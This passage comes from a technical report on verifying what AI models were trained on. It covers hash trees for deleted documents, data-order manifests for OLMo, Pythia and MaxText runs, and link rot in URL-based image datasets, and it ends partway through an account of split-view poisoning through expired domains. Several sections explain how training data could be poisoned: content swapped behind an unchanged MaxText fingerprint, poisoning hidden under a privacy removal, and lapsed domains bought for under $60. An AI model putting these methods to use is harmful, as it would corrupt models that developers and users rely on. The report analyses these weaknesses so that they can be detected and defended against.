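A hash tree lets a developer delete a document without losing the commitment to all the others. If a developer has to delete D3 from the eight-document corpus in the previous section, they can erase its text but keep its hash, h3. A checker can then hash the other seven documents, put h3 in third place and compute the original root.

The developer also publishes a signed removal log. Each entry gives the document's position, hash and length in tokens, along with the date and general reason for removal. A single request may need several entries in Dolma 3, because Ettinger and colleagues repeated the highest-rated web text up to seven times.

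Git LFS offers a crude version of the same thing. If the owner deletes a large file but doesn't rewrite the Git history, the pointer still records the file's hash and size. But developers usually pack many thousands of documents into each file, and file hashes can't show whether the developer removed one document or rewrote them all. A useful log therefore needs document hashes.

| Who checks | What they can confirm | What limits the check |
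|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the public corpus and the log | The remaining documents are unchanged, and the log lists every gap | The deleted text is unavailable |
| An author with a copy of the deleted text | That text was in the corpus | The copy must match byte for byte, including any changes the filters made |
| Someone who downloaded the corpus earlier | What each deleted document contained, and whether the stated reason is plausible | Keeping the copy may be illegal |
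| A court or auditor with a sealed copy | The same, without making the text public | The developer must have deposited the copy before deleting the text |

For child sexual abuse material, a sealed copy is generally not an option, since only a few authorised bodies may lawfully hold it.

A dishonest developer can delete a document that would reveal poisoning or copyright infringement and record the deletion as a privacy request. The hash prevents the developer from later substituting a harmless document, but nobody can check the stated reason without the text. Since poisoning may take very few documents, even a short log of deletions could hide it. A corpus that already has gaps when the developer first publishes it deserves particular suspicion, because no outsider has had the chance to copy the missing text.

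Deletions also make it harder to repeat the training. Removing one document shifts the boundaries between training instances in all the text after it. A checker can prevent this shift by using the token count in the log to leave a gap of the right length, but still can't exactly rebuild the batch that contained the document.

A small number of deletions can affect much of a training run. At about four million tokens a batch, one pass through the version of Dolma described in the 2024 paper takes roughly 640,000 batches. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 batches divides the run into about 640 segments. A thousand deletions scattered at random would leave gaps in nearly four-fifths of those segments, even though they remove fewer than one document in four million. A checker could repeat only the remaining fifth exactly, and would have to ask someone with a sealed copy to run the others.

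### What a retained hash can reveal

A retained hash lets people test guesses about the deleted text, even when the document is long, if they already know most of what it said. Suppose a deleted staff page followed a template that is still public, and the only unknown details are a date of birth within the past century and a four-digit telephone extension. At ten million hashes a second, a computer could try all of the roughly 365 million combinations in under a minute.

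Even when the text is too long to guess, anyone with an old copy of a web page can try to confirm that it was in the corpus. This may do little harm for a deleted novel, whose author might welcome the evidence, but if the page was about someone's illness, the log would confirm that a copy in another archive is the one the person wanted removed. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data-protection authorities, said in a 2014 opinion that hashing personal data pseudonymises it but does not make it anonymous. A developer who keeps the hash after a privacy request may therefore still hold personal data.

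The document's position can also reveal what it was about. Ettinger and colleagues sorted Dolma 3's web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, and the pool's folder names include both. A log entry that points to a folder of political pages reveals the subject of the deleted page. The log could use positions in a shuffled list instead, provided the developer committed to that list from the start.

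Adding a random value to each document before hashing, as in the previous section, can also protect deleted documents. The developer computes each hash as H(0 ‖ r ‖ document), where r is the random value, and publishes the values with the corpus, since they don't have to be secret while the documents are public. For Dolma, this would add about 70 gigabytes at 16 bytes per value. To remove a document, the developer deletes its text and random value but keeps the hash. The remaining documents can still be checked against the original root, but someone who correctly guesses the deleted text can no longer confirm the guess.

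People who downloaded the corpus earlier still have the random value, but they also have the text. The developer could give the author the random value before deleting it, or leave it with an auditor, so that the author can still check. The developer has to include the random values when first building the tree, because adding them later changes every hash and therefore the root.

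## Data-order manifests: from corpus files to training batches

A hash can establish the exact contents of every document in a corpus, but not what a model processes at each step of training. A data-order manifest adds this information by listing the tokenised files and the settings that the training program used to cut, shuffle and group them.

### How OLMo-core builds batches

OLMo-core is Ai2's current training library. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* explains how to prepare the files, and OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* contains the code that shuffles and batches them. The simplest method has five steps:

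1. **Tokenise.** The developer converts each document into a list of token numbers, adds a marker at the end, and writes the lists one after another into files. Each file is a flat array of numbers.
2. **Concatenate.** The training program treats the files as one long sequence, in a fixed order.
3. **Cut.** The program cuts the sequence into training instances of equal length and numbers them from 0. It drops any tokens left over at the end of each file.
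4. **Shuffle.** The program shuffles the instance numbers and saves the result in a "global indices" file. The shuffle depends on a random seed and on the epoch, the number of the current pass through the data.
5. **Split.** The program takes the shuffled numbers one batch at a time, drops an incomplete batch at the end, and deals out each batch's instances to the machines in turn.

The rule about leftover tokens is easy to miss. Google's training library MaxText can read Ai2's files, and its *Source code for maxtext.input_pipeline.olmo_data* applies the rule to each file separately to match OLMo-core.

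### A toy example

Suppose a corpus has three files with 10, 7 and 9 tokens, and the sequence length is four.

| File | Tokens | Instances | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 to a10 | 0: a1–a4; 1: a5–a8 | a9, a10 |
| B | b1 to b7 | 2: b1–b4 | b5, b6, b7 |
| C | c1 to c9 | 3: c1–c4; 4: c5–c8 | c9 |

Suppose also that the shuffle gives the order 3, 0, 4, 2, 1 and that a batch contains two instances. The first batch is instances 3 and 0, and the second is 4 and 2. Instance 1 can't fill a batch alone, so the program drops it. With two machines, one processes instance 3 and then 4, while the other processes 0 and then 2. The model trains on 16 of the 26 tokens.

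In a second epoch the program shuffles again, so instance 1 will probably be used. The six tokens at the ends of the files are never used, however many epochs the developer runs. These losses are tiny in a real corpus. Google's *Source code for maxtext.input_pipeline.olmo_data_grain* mentions an Ai2 mix of 950 files and 724 million instances. At 8,192 tokens each, those instances contain the 5.93 trillion tokens that Ai2 reports for Olmo 3 7B, and the ends of the files can hold at most 7.8 million more. But a document that falls entirely within a dropped ending can have a valid inclusion proof without having affected the weights.

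A checker who joins the three files before cutting them gets six instances instead of five, and the third is a9, a10, b1, b2. Deleting text can cause similar trouble. Removing two tokens from file A still leaves it with two instances and doesn't affect files B and C. Removing three leaves file A with only one, so the instances in B and C get new numbers and the program shuffles a list of four instead of five, which can change every batch in the run.

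The shuffled list contains no information about the text. For a given seed and epoch, this method produces the same global indices file for any corpus that yields five instances. A published order file is therefore useful only with an ordered list of the token files, and that list needs hashes to show that the files are the originals.

### What the manifest has to record

| Field | Why a checker needs it |
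|---|---|
| Names, order and hashes of the token files | Swapping two files renumbers the instances |
| Tokeniser files and bytes per token | The same bytes can represent different tokens |
| Sequence length | Halving it roughly doubles the number of instances and changes the shuffle |
| Packing method | The same documents can form different instances |
| Load-time filters | An instance can be in a batch without affecting the weights |
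| Seed, shuffle method and software version | Each can change the order |
| Epoch, and the step at which the run stopped | The last pass may be incomplete |
| Batch size, and any changes to it | The same shuffled list can give different batches |
| Restarts, abandoned steps and skipped batches | The run may depart from the planned order |
| Every later training stage and merge | The released weights may come from several runs |

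The number of bytes per token matters for Ai2's files because they lack the header that normally gives it. MaxText's guide to using the files, *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, calls their ".npy" extension misleading for this reason.

Packing is how a program fits documents into instances. Besides the simple method, OLMo-core can pack whole documents together with as little padding as possible, give each document its own padded instance, or cut documents into chunks and interleave them. When packing whole documents, the developer can split a long document across instances or discard the excess. If the excess is discarded, part of a declared document never reaches the model, so the manifest has to record that choice too. Another option, masking, keeps the same tokens in each instance but prevents the model from using one document to predict the next, which changes the update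 to the weights.

Filters can also act after the program has chosen a batch. A newer loader in OLMo-core, shown in *Source code for olmo_core.data.composable.data_loader*, has an optional filter that flags an instance if it repeats a run of 1 to 13 tokens at least 32 times. According to MaxText's guide, training then ignores the prediction error on that instance, so it stays in the batch but the model learns nothing from it. A checker who didn't know about the filter might test the model on that text, find no sign of it, and wrongly conclude that the developer had declared data it never used.

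The newer loader also offers three ways to shuffle several sources of text: mixing them all together, shuffling each one and reading them in sequence, or alternating between them. When it alternates, it takes an equal number of instances from each source and stops when the shortest runs out, so part of every longer source goes unread in that epoch. A developer can also add new sources at a restart, provided the run hasn't gone past the original ones. A manifest written before the restart would then omit some of the training data.

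Restarts can also repeat data. With each checkpoint, the loader saves its position as a number of tokens. On restarting, it divides this number by the batch size and rounds down to find the next batch. Suppose a run has processed three batches of eight tokens and is restarted with batches of 16. Since 24 ÷ 16 rounds down to one, the run resumes after the 16th token and processes the third batch again. OLMo-core blocks this kind of change in the middle of a run, but the newer loader doesn't check for it at a restart.

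A crash can also leave a run with abandoned steps. If training fails at step 1,400 and resumes from the checkpoint at step 1,000, the lost 400 steps have no effect on the final weights. The manifest should list the batches that led to the final weights and mark the others as abandoned. It should also identify any batches the developer skipped, for example because training had become unstable.

Manifests need the same level of detail for later training stages. The OLMo 2 instructions in Ai2's *OLMo*, a code repository, list four second-stage runs for the 13B model, three on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion, and Ai2 averaged the weights from all four. The longest run and one of the shorter runs both use seed 2662, so the seed alone doesn't identify a run. Dividing tokens by steps gives batches of about 2.1 million tokens for the 1B model, 4.2 million for the 7B and 8.4 million for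 the 13B, so the same step number corresponds to a different amount of text for each model.

### The order records for Pythia and OLMo

EleutherAI's Pythia models have an unusually complete record of the order of their training data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe training models of eight sizes on the Pile in the same order, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch. They released a script that reads out the contents of any batch.

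EleutherAI also published the data in its shuffled order, so a checker can find a batch by its position alone. This dataset, *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, has twenty data files of 30 gigabytes each and one of 78.3 megabytes. Their total size matches 143,000 batches at two bytes per token, if each instance includes a 2,049th token for the model to predict last. The Hugging Face user pietrolesci has repackaged Pythia's data by batch number and explains how the batches correspond to checkpoints. For example, the checkpoint at step 1,000 comes after batches 0 to 999.

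EleutherAI trained a second set of models on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. In instructions reproduced by the software index ecosyste.ms, it gives a SHA-256 hash for that version's complete token file and recommends downloading the file rather than tokenising the text again, to be sure of getting the same order.

The record also shows that "trained on the Pile" is not quite accurate, because the models trained on just under 300 billion of the standard Pile's 334 billion tokens. To identify the tenth or so that they never processed, a checker needs both the data order and the stopping point. *Pile Preshuffled Seeds* contains order files for PolyPythias, a set of 45 later runs that repeat the smaller Pythia models with different seeds. Each seed has three files, which give the order of the documents, the starting point of each instance and the shuffled order of the instances.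 At four bytes per entry, the third file has room for about 162 million instances, enough for a full pass through the Pile, but each run used only the first 146.4 million.

PolyPythias also shows why a single field called "seed" is ambiguous. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* describes some variants that differ only in their data order and others that differ only in their initial weights. A manifest should list the data-order seed and the weight-initialization seed separately.

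Some of Pythia's checkpoint labels don't match the actual training step. EleutherAI trained early versions of three models with batches twice as large and half as many steps, then renamed the checkpoints to match the other models. The checkpoint labelled "step1000" for those versions is from step 500. It was trained on the same number of tokens as the other models' "step1000" checkpoints, but retraining it with the usual batch size would take twice as many updates.

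The end-of-document markers are another difficulty. In *No EOD Tokens in EleutherAI/pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled*, markschoene reported on GitHub that the marker is token number 0 but that the smallest token number in the released data was 2. Without markers, a checker can't easily tell where each document ends. If the original training data included them, restoring them would also shift the boundaries between instances.

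For the first OLMo models, Ai2 published the shuffled order separately from the text. An earlier version of the instructions in *OLMo* links to one global indices file for each epoch, including two for OLMo-7B, and provides a short program that prints the tokens in any batch. Anyone using the program must first download the token files and update their locations in the training configuration, keeping the files in the same order. The instructions give no hashes for the order files. For the first stage of OLMo 2, they link to training configurations and compressed tables of the training data instead.

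An order file is of little use to outsiders who can't identify its corpus. *This data is from 13B-en training* accompanies the shuffled indices from an earlier training run, but identifies the corpus only by its folder on a computing cluster. Anyone without access to that folder can see the order of the instance numbers but not the text they refer to.

### Why the Gemstones order is an approximation

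The Gemstones models range from about 50 million to 2 billion parameters and were trained on text from the first billion rows of Dolma 1.7. According to the card for *Gemstones Training Dataset*, the published order is an approximation, and only rerunning the training code would reproduce the batches perfectly.

The difficulty comes from how the program divided the data. It shuffled the list of files and assigned them to the processors in turn. Each processor then loaded four files at a time and shuffled their contents in a temporary buffer. The order therefore depended on the number of processors, which ranged from 64 for the smallest models to 512 for the largest. The developers designed the system so that all the models would have processed the same rows after about every 8.6 billion tokens, but their batches could differ between those points.

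The developers didn't publish a log of the original batches. They simulated the 256 processors that had trained the models of about one billion parameters, and saved what each would have read. The result should show roughly when a model processed a document, but a checker who wants to retrain from one checkpoint to the next needs the exact batches. The developers could have recorded those by saving instance numbers during training. At four bytes each, even the numbers for the 724 million instances in Ai2's mix would take up only 2.9 gigabytes.

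OLMo-core avoids this dependence on the number of machines by choosing each batch before dividing it. Levanter, another training library, also aims to produce the same batches in the same order on a cluster of any size, according to its *Data Loader Design*.

Unlike OLMo-core's loader, MaxText's loader for OLMo data gives each machine a continuous block of the shuffled list, although comments in its code describe the shuffle as mirroring OLMo-core's. With the toy order 3, 0, 4, 2, 1, one machine gets instances 3 and 0 and the other gets 4 and 2, so the first batch is 3 and 4 rather than 3 and 0. MaxText also hashes the seed and epoch together, whereas OLMo-core adds them. Copying the seed from an OLMo-core run into MaxText therefore won't reproduce that run's batches, and a manifest for a MaxText run has to include the number of machines.

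### What MaxText's fingerprint covers

MaxText computes a SHA-256 fingerprint for each set of OLMo data. The hash covers these fields:

- the version of the index format
- the sequence length
- the data type, such as four-byte integers
- the tokeniser's name
- the path and token count of each file, in order

According to a comment in the code, the fingerprint exists because changing any of these fields would change the order of the instances, and a run resumed from a checkpoint would then train on different batches without warning. The fingerprint is well suited to catching a missing file, a reordered list or the wrong sequence length.

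However, the fingerprint doesn't cover the contents of the files. MaxText can calculate a token count from a file's size without reading any of the tokens. In the toy example, someone could replace all nine tokens in file C with nine others without changing the fingerprint. An attacker with access to the storage could use this to plant text before or during a run, provided the new file had the same path and length.

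The fingerprint does not cover the shuffle seed either, so two runs with the same files in different orders share a fingerprint. MaxText keeps the seed in the settings of a separate component, the sampler. The fingerprint also excludes the load-time filter.

The fingerprint includes each file's full path, so two teams with identical copies of the data in differently named folders will compute different fingerprints. However, the "path remap" setting makes the program read from another folder without changing the fingerprint.

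When MaxText loads a saved index, it reads the stored fingerprint rather than computing it again, so someone could edit the list of files and leave the old fingerprint in place. A checker should always recompute the fingerprint from the list.

These are limitations only if someone treats the fingerprint as proof of the training data. Other libraries also use similar records to manage stored data. Levanter keeps a ledger of document counts to make accidental reuse of the wrong cache less likely, and NVIDIA's *datasets package* uses a hash to tell saved indices apart.

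### Turning the fingerprint into a commitment

A developer could extend MaxText's fingerprint to commit to both content and order. Before training, the developer would prepare three records, each in a canonical form:

1. **Files.** List each file's name relative to the dataset's main folder, its token count and the SHA-256 hash of its contents, in training order. Leaving out the storage location allows two people with identical copies to get the same result.
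2. **Settings.** Give the hash of the tokeniser files, the data type, sequence length, packing method, filters, batch size, number of machines and code version, with separate seeds for the data order and the initial weights.
3. **Order.** Give the hash of the global indices file for each planned epoch. The seed alone is less reliable, because NumPy, the library that does the shuffling, doesn't promise that a seed will give the same order in future versions.

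If F, S and O are the SHA-256 hashes of these records, the commitment is

C = H(F ‖ S ‖ O)

Changing one token in a file now changes that file's hash, then F and then C. Changing the shuffle changes O and therefore C. The developer can sign and timestamp C before training begins. Most of the extra work is reading the data once. At four bytes per token, the 5.93-trillion-token mix takes up 23.7 terabytes, so hashing it at one gigabyte a second would take less than seven hours.

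This commitment covers only the plan, since nobody can know in advance when a run will crash. The developer also needs a log of the batches that the program actually used. Let B(k) be the hash of the tokens in batch k, in order, together with any filter flags. The log starts with L(0) = C and adds one value after each step:

L(k) = H(L(k − 1) ‖ k ‖ B(k))

Each value in the log depends on all the earlier ones, so inserting, removing or reordering a batch changes every later value. The developer can publish the latest value with each checkpoint, along with the checkpoint's hash. If the run returns to step 1,000 after a crash, the log continues from L(1,000), and the developer keeps the abandoned branch in a separate list. A later training stage starts a new log whose first entry includes the hash of the stage's starting weights.

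The developer can also build a hash tree over the values of B(k), so that people can check a single batch without downloading the corpus. For OLMo-7B's run of more than half a million steps, a proof for one batch would contain 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The batch, about 4.2 million tokens, would take 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per token.

A dishonest developer could still log one set of batches and train on another. But a developer who publishes the log during training must choose any false batches before knowing which segments a checker will ask to replay.

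## Link rot and changed content in datasets published as URLs

Hash trees and data-order manifests are useful only while somebody still has the data. Many image and video datasets are published as lists of URLs, without the files themselves. Each entry in LAION-5B, for example, has a URL, a caption and details such as the image's size and language, according to *LAION-5B* (2022). To train on the full dataset, a developer has to download billions of images from websites that LAION doesn't control. A second developer who uses the same list a year later will get a different set of images.

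### Why developers publish links

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for publishing URLs instead of files: storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images in LAION-5B would take up several hundred terabytes, and most of them belong to other people. For video, the survey *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024) cites YouTube's terms of service, which restrict downloading. Datasets built from YouTube therefore usually list each video's URL with a start and end time.

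A list of URLs can be out of date before it is published. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco et al., 2023) introduces CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images with captions. Gadre and colleagues took the URLs from Common Crawl's snapshots for 2014 to 2022, then downloaded the images from live websites between December 2022 and March 2023. More than half of the roughly 40 billion attempted downloads failed, leaving 16.8 billion images. The researchers say the dataset is too large to archive and they can't guarantee that the images will stay online or unchanged. They publish a SHA-256 hash for each image so that later users can detect changes.

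Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that anyone who wants CommonPool has to scrape the web again. The download program blurs faces by default, but users can turn this off. Two people can therefore receive identical files but train on different pixels, and hashes of the files as received won't show the difference.

### Link rot

The blog post *pew research on link rot* (2024) distinguishes link rot, where a URL no longer works, from content drift, where it works but returns something different. The post quotes a Pew Research Center study, which found that 25 per cent of pages collected from 2013 to 2023 were inaccessible by October 2023. That figure is made up of 16 per cent where the page had gone but the website still worked, and 9 per cent where the whole website had gone.

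Other estimates are much higher. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), a study from Old Dominion University, classed 64.7 per cent of its sample as dead in 2023. Even among URLs that the Internet Archive had first saved between 2012 and 2021, only about 40 per cent still worked. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) compares several such studies and notes that results depend on the context and the sample, so a general figure for the web is a poor guide to any particular dataset.

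Most of the figures for training datasets come from papers on other subjects. *COSMOS* (2024) and *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) are about training image-text models, and *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) is about testing whether an image generator was trained on a given picture. For *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues downloaded images to write new captions for them. *CineMME* (2026) presents a test set for video models.

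| Dataset | Date of check or report | Share unavailable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 2023 | 12% | Carlini and colleagues |
| LAION-5B (2022) | 2023 | About 10% | *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* |
| YFCC15M | 2024 | 8.6% | *COSMOS* |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 2024 | 19.4% | *COSMOS* |
| DataComp-1B (2023) | 2024 | 19% | *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* |
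| DataComp, 372 million URLs | April 2026 | 24% | Oh and colleagues |
| AudioSet, YouTube clips (2017) | March 2024 | 18% | *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* |
| CineMME, YouTube videos (2026) | July 2026 | 5% | *CineMME* |

These losses vary in speed. Conceptual Captions 3M lost 12 per cent in five years, while DataComp-1B lost more than that in less than two. The rate also depends heavily on the host. AudioSet has lost about 3 per cent of its clips a year, but *HAPACT* (2026) cites a finding that Movieclips, a YouTube channel of film clips, lost only 0.3 per cent of its videos in eight months of 2020.

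The result also depends on the download method. Of the 89 million downloads that failed for Oh and colleagues, the server refused the request in 24 million cases (error 403) and couldn't find the image in 23.6 million (error 404). A refusal may mean only that the website blocks automated downloads but would still show the image in a browser. Another 10.9 million addresses had domain names that the program couldn't find. Oh and colleagues considered only 39.6 per cent of the images usable, but that figure isn't a measure of link rot, because most of the losses beyond the failed downloads came from a rule that discarded images less than 256 pixels on their shorter side.

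### Content drift

For Conceptual Captions 3M, Carlini and colleagues had the original image files from 2018, so they could measure drift directly. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Link rot therefore accounted for 0.4 million of the missing or changed images and drift for 1.8 million, so checking only for dead links would have missed about four-fifths of them.

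Much of this drift is probably harmless. Websites recompress, resize or crop images, or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes produces a new SHA-256 hash. But some URLs return something else entirely. Carlini and colleagues found a resold domain that returned an advertisement for every image request. *Theia* (2026), which describes rebuilding part of an image dataset from its URLs, warns of error pages that a download program saves as images. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can also choose what its URLs return.

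Nobody had saved the original files for LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't compare hashes. They compared CLIP embeddings instead. CLIP is a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to images with similar content. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

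The cosine similarity of two embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing images, equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Carlini and colleagues counted an image as changed if the similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99, which means an angle of more than about 8 degrees. By this measure, 175 million images (43 per cent of the dataset) had changed by April 2022, and 183 million (45 per cent) by August 2022.

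These numbers aren't comparable with the hash results for Conceptual Captions. A slightly recompressed image has a different hash but can stay above 0.99 and count as unchanged. A crop or a new watermark could push an image below 0.99 even if a person would call it the same picture.

The timing is also odd. The count reached 175 million within five months of the November 2021 reference copy, then rose by only 8 million in the next four months, compared with about 140 million at the earlier rate. The changed images were also spread across 4.1 million of the list's 5.6 million domains. Many of the differences may have come from the dataset's makers and Carlini and colleagues downloading, resizing and processing the images differently, rather than from changes on the websites. The 175 million is therefore better read as the number of images whose embeddings changed than as the number of images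 replaced on the websites.

### What a strict hash check costs

After Carlini and colleagues reported these weaknesses, the makers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M and LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes of the image contents. LAION-5B had previously included hashes of only the URL and caption text, which still match if the image at the URL changes. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check each image's hash to img2dataset, the most popular download program.

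Nobody had saved LAION-400M's original files, so the image hashes added later presumably describe a later download. People can use them to check whether they have that later version, but not to establish what a model trained in 2021 processed.

A strict check discards every image whose hash doesn't match. For Conceptual Captions 3M in 2023, it would have kept a third of the original dataset. Someone trying to replicate a model therefore has to choose between fidelity and size:

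| Choice | Images | Exact copies of the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only images with matching hashes | 1.1 million | All |
| Keep every image that downloads | 2.9 million | 38% |
| Also replace missing images with new ones | 3.3 million | 33% |

*Theia* set a target of exactly 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a much larger list of photographs of disasters and other incidents. Whenever a link failed, its download program took another from the remaining 1.7 million. This is sensible for someone who just needs enough training images, but it makes the selection depend on which links failed that day.

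A perceptual hash is a possible compromise. Unlike SHA-256, it is designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, so checking against it would keep many of the resized and recompressed images. COYO-700M, another image list, includes hashes of this kind. However, an attacker can alter a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the method is suitable only for changes that are not malicious.

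### How lost images affect a model

Gadre and colleagues trained small CLIP models on random subsets of a pool of 12.8 million images, using the same number of training steps each time. They tested how often the models identified the subject of a photograph in ImageNet, a standard test set.

| Share of the pool used | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.2% |
| 75%, chosen at random | 7.8% |
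| 50%, chosen at random | 4.5% |
| 25%, chosen at random | 2.3% |
| 50%, with the best match between image and caption | 10.6% |

These models were weak, and they trained on even the full pool about ten times over, so the exact drops may not apply to larger runs. But the two 50 per cent results show that a model's accuracy depends heavily on which images are missing. Link rot and drift don't remove images at random, because all of a website's images can drop out together when the site closes or recompresses them. The dataset may then lose most of its examples of a particular subject.

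*Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports a CLIP replication trained on an incomplete download of DataComp, with less than 90 per cent of the images. The models came close to the published results but didn't match them. The missing images may explain the gap, but so may other differences in training, and the two explanations can't be separated without the full dataset.

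Missing images are a bigger problem for repeating a segment of training exactly. At one of DataComp's standard scales, a batch contains 4,096 images. If one image in a thousand is missing or changed, the chance that a random batch is intact is 0.999^4096, or less than 2 per cent. At the loss rates for Conceptual Captions, practically no batch would be intact. Exact replay is therefore impossible unless somebody has kept the downloaded files.

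When a dataset is published as URLs, it can be uncertain whether even a single image was in the training data. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* acknowledges that an image on LAION's list may not have been in the data for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, because the website's owner could have edited or deleted it. An inclusion proof wouldn't show whether the image was in the data, because it would cover only the address, as with Dolma's list of download addresses.

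### Hosted files and archived copies

The simplest remedy is to publish the files themselves, but the dataset's maker needs permission to copy them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) presents about 12 million images that its makers believe are in the public domain and host themselves. This also shifts the load of repeated downloads away from the original websites, many of which belong to public institutions. If the makers have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. The replacement keeps the dataset's size and general character stable, but it has a different hash, so a checker still needs a record of the change.

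*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) takes a similar approach with CommonCatalog, a collection of images under Creative Commons licences, which allow people to store and share copies. These images rarely have useful captions, so another model has to write them, and the manifest should include hashes of those captions too. Both collections have fewer than 20 million images, according to Oh and colleagues, compared with billions in LAION-5B and CommonPool. They are good replacements in new, smaller projects, but they don't help anyone check a model already trained on a URL list.

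Another option is content-addressed storage, such as IPFS or BitTorrent, which *ScatSpotter* (2024) recommends. A file's identifier in these systems depends on a hash of its contents, so the contents can't change unnoticed under the same identifier. Links can still rot, because somebody has to keep a copy online.

A text dataset can refer to an archive instead of live pages. Common Crawl saves each page it downloads as a separate record, with a SHA-1 hash of the content it received. A manifest can list the archive file, the record's position in it and the hash, so that a checker can retrieve the same bytes years later unless the archive has removed them. Because SHA-1 is weak, the dataset's maker should also publish a SHA-256 hash. Both hashes cover the page as received, so the checker also needs the original extraction program to reproduce the corpus text.

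Common Crawl is much less useful for image datasets because it mainly saves the pages that link to images, not the images. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has copies of some images, but it may have saved them months before or after the dataset's maker did. A list of SHA-256 hashes lets anyone check whether a copy matches the original, wherever the copy comes from. The hashes for all of LAION-5B would take up about 187 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of the images.

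*CROWD* (2026), a dataset of dashcam footage on YouTube, relies on weaker checks. Users compare each video's duration and frame rate with the recorded values, which catches most wrong videos but not an edited one of the same length. They should also report what share of the footage they could retrieve. That share doesn't identify which footage is missing, so two people who each retrieve 90 per cent of a dataset may have only 80 per cent of it in common.

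The model's developer can best prevent this uncertainty, because the model was trained on the developer's own download, not the files the dataset's maker once had. For each URL, the developer can record the date, whether the download succeeded, the hash of the file as received, and the hash of the image after any resizing or blurring. Even if the developer can't legally share the images, anyone who finds a copy elsewhere can then check its hash against the training record.

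## Split-view poisoning through expired domains

Most of the changed images in URL datasets are probably harmless, but the same weakness lets someone replace images on purpose. In split-view poisoning, people who later download from a URL list receive different content from what the dataset's maker saw. Carlini and colleagues named the attack in the paper where they measured how images had changed. They studied a cheap form of it, in which the attacker buys expired domain names.

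### Why a fixed list doesn't fix the images

People lease domain names, usually a year at a time. If the owner of a photography website stops paying, someone else can lease the name and decide what its addresses return. Suppose a dataset pairs an image address on that website with the caption "an apple on a table", and the address returned a photograph of an apple when the dataset's maker added it. A developer who downloads the images after the name changes hands gets whatever the new owner has put at that address, still paired with the same caption.

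The list of image URLs and captions doesn't change, so its hash still matches, and the developer can honestly report having trained on the published dataset. The domain's new owner can change the images but not the captions, which are part of the list. This affects only people who download the images after the purchase.

An attacker could get the same result by breaking into a website, pressuring its owner or altering unencrypted traffic. Carlini and colleagues focused on lapsed domains because exploiting them takes none of this effort.

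### How much of each dataset was for sale

The researchers examined ten image datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. They used two data centres to look up every domain in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar, a company that leases domain names, offered it for sale in August. They left out names that squatters were holding for resale, since buying those is often slow and expensive.

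The table shows the share of each dataset that a buyer could have controlled by spending $10,000 on expired domains, buying those with the most images per dollar first. The image counts are rough estimates calculated from the rounded shares.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 | Buyable images, approximately | Downloads a month, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
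| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.02% | 460,000 | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.03% | 680,000 | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.03% | 380,000 | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.15% | 1,100,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.06% | 240,000 | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.15% | 18,000 | 33 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3 | 1.04% | 0.11% | 3,300 | 29 |
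| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.23% | 6,000 | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.79% | 800 | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.48% | 300 | 15 |

An attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of any of the ten datasets for less than $60 a year. That share is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. Carlini and Terzis had earlier poisoned models of this kind by altering about the same share of the training data, although they assumed an attacker who could also change the captions.

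Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but age isn't the only factor. COYO-700M had a larger expired share than Conceptual Captions 3M, which was four years older. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, 0.15 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for under $10,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, so some of the earliest domains had time to lapse.

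### Who was still downloading

Buying a lapsed domain only works as an attack if people are still downloading images from it. To find out whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each list, three that hosted many of its images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests that arrived. Their server answered each image request with a "not found" error, so downloaders skipped the image and the study did not poison any datasets.

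The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions within the same period:

- It requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six.
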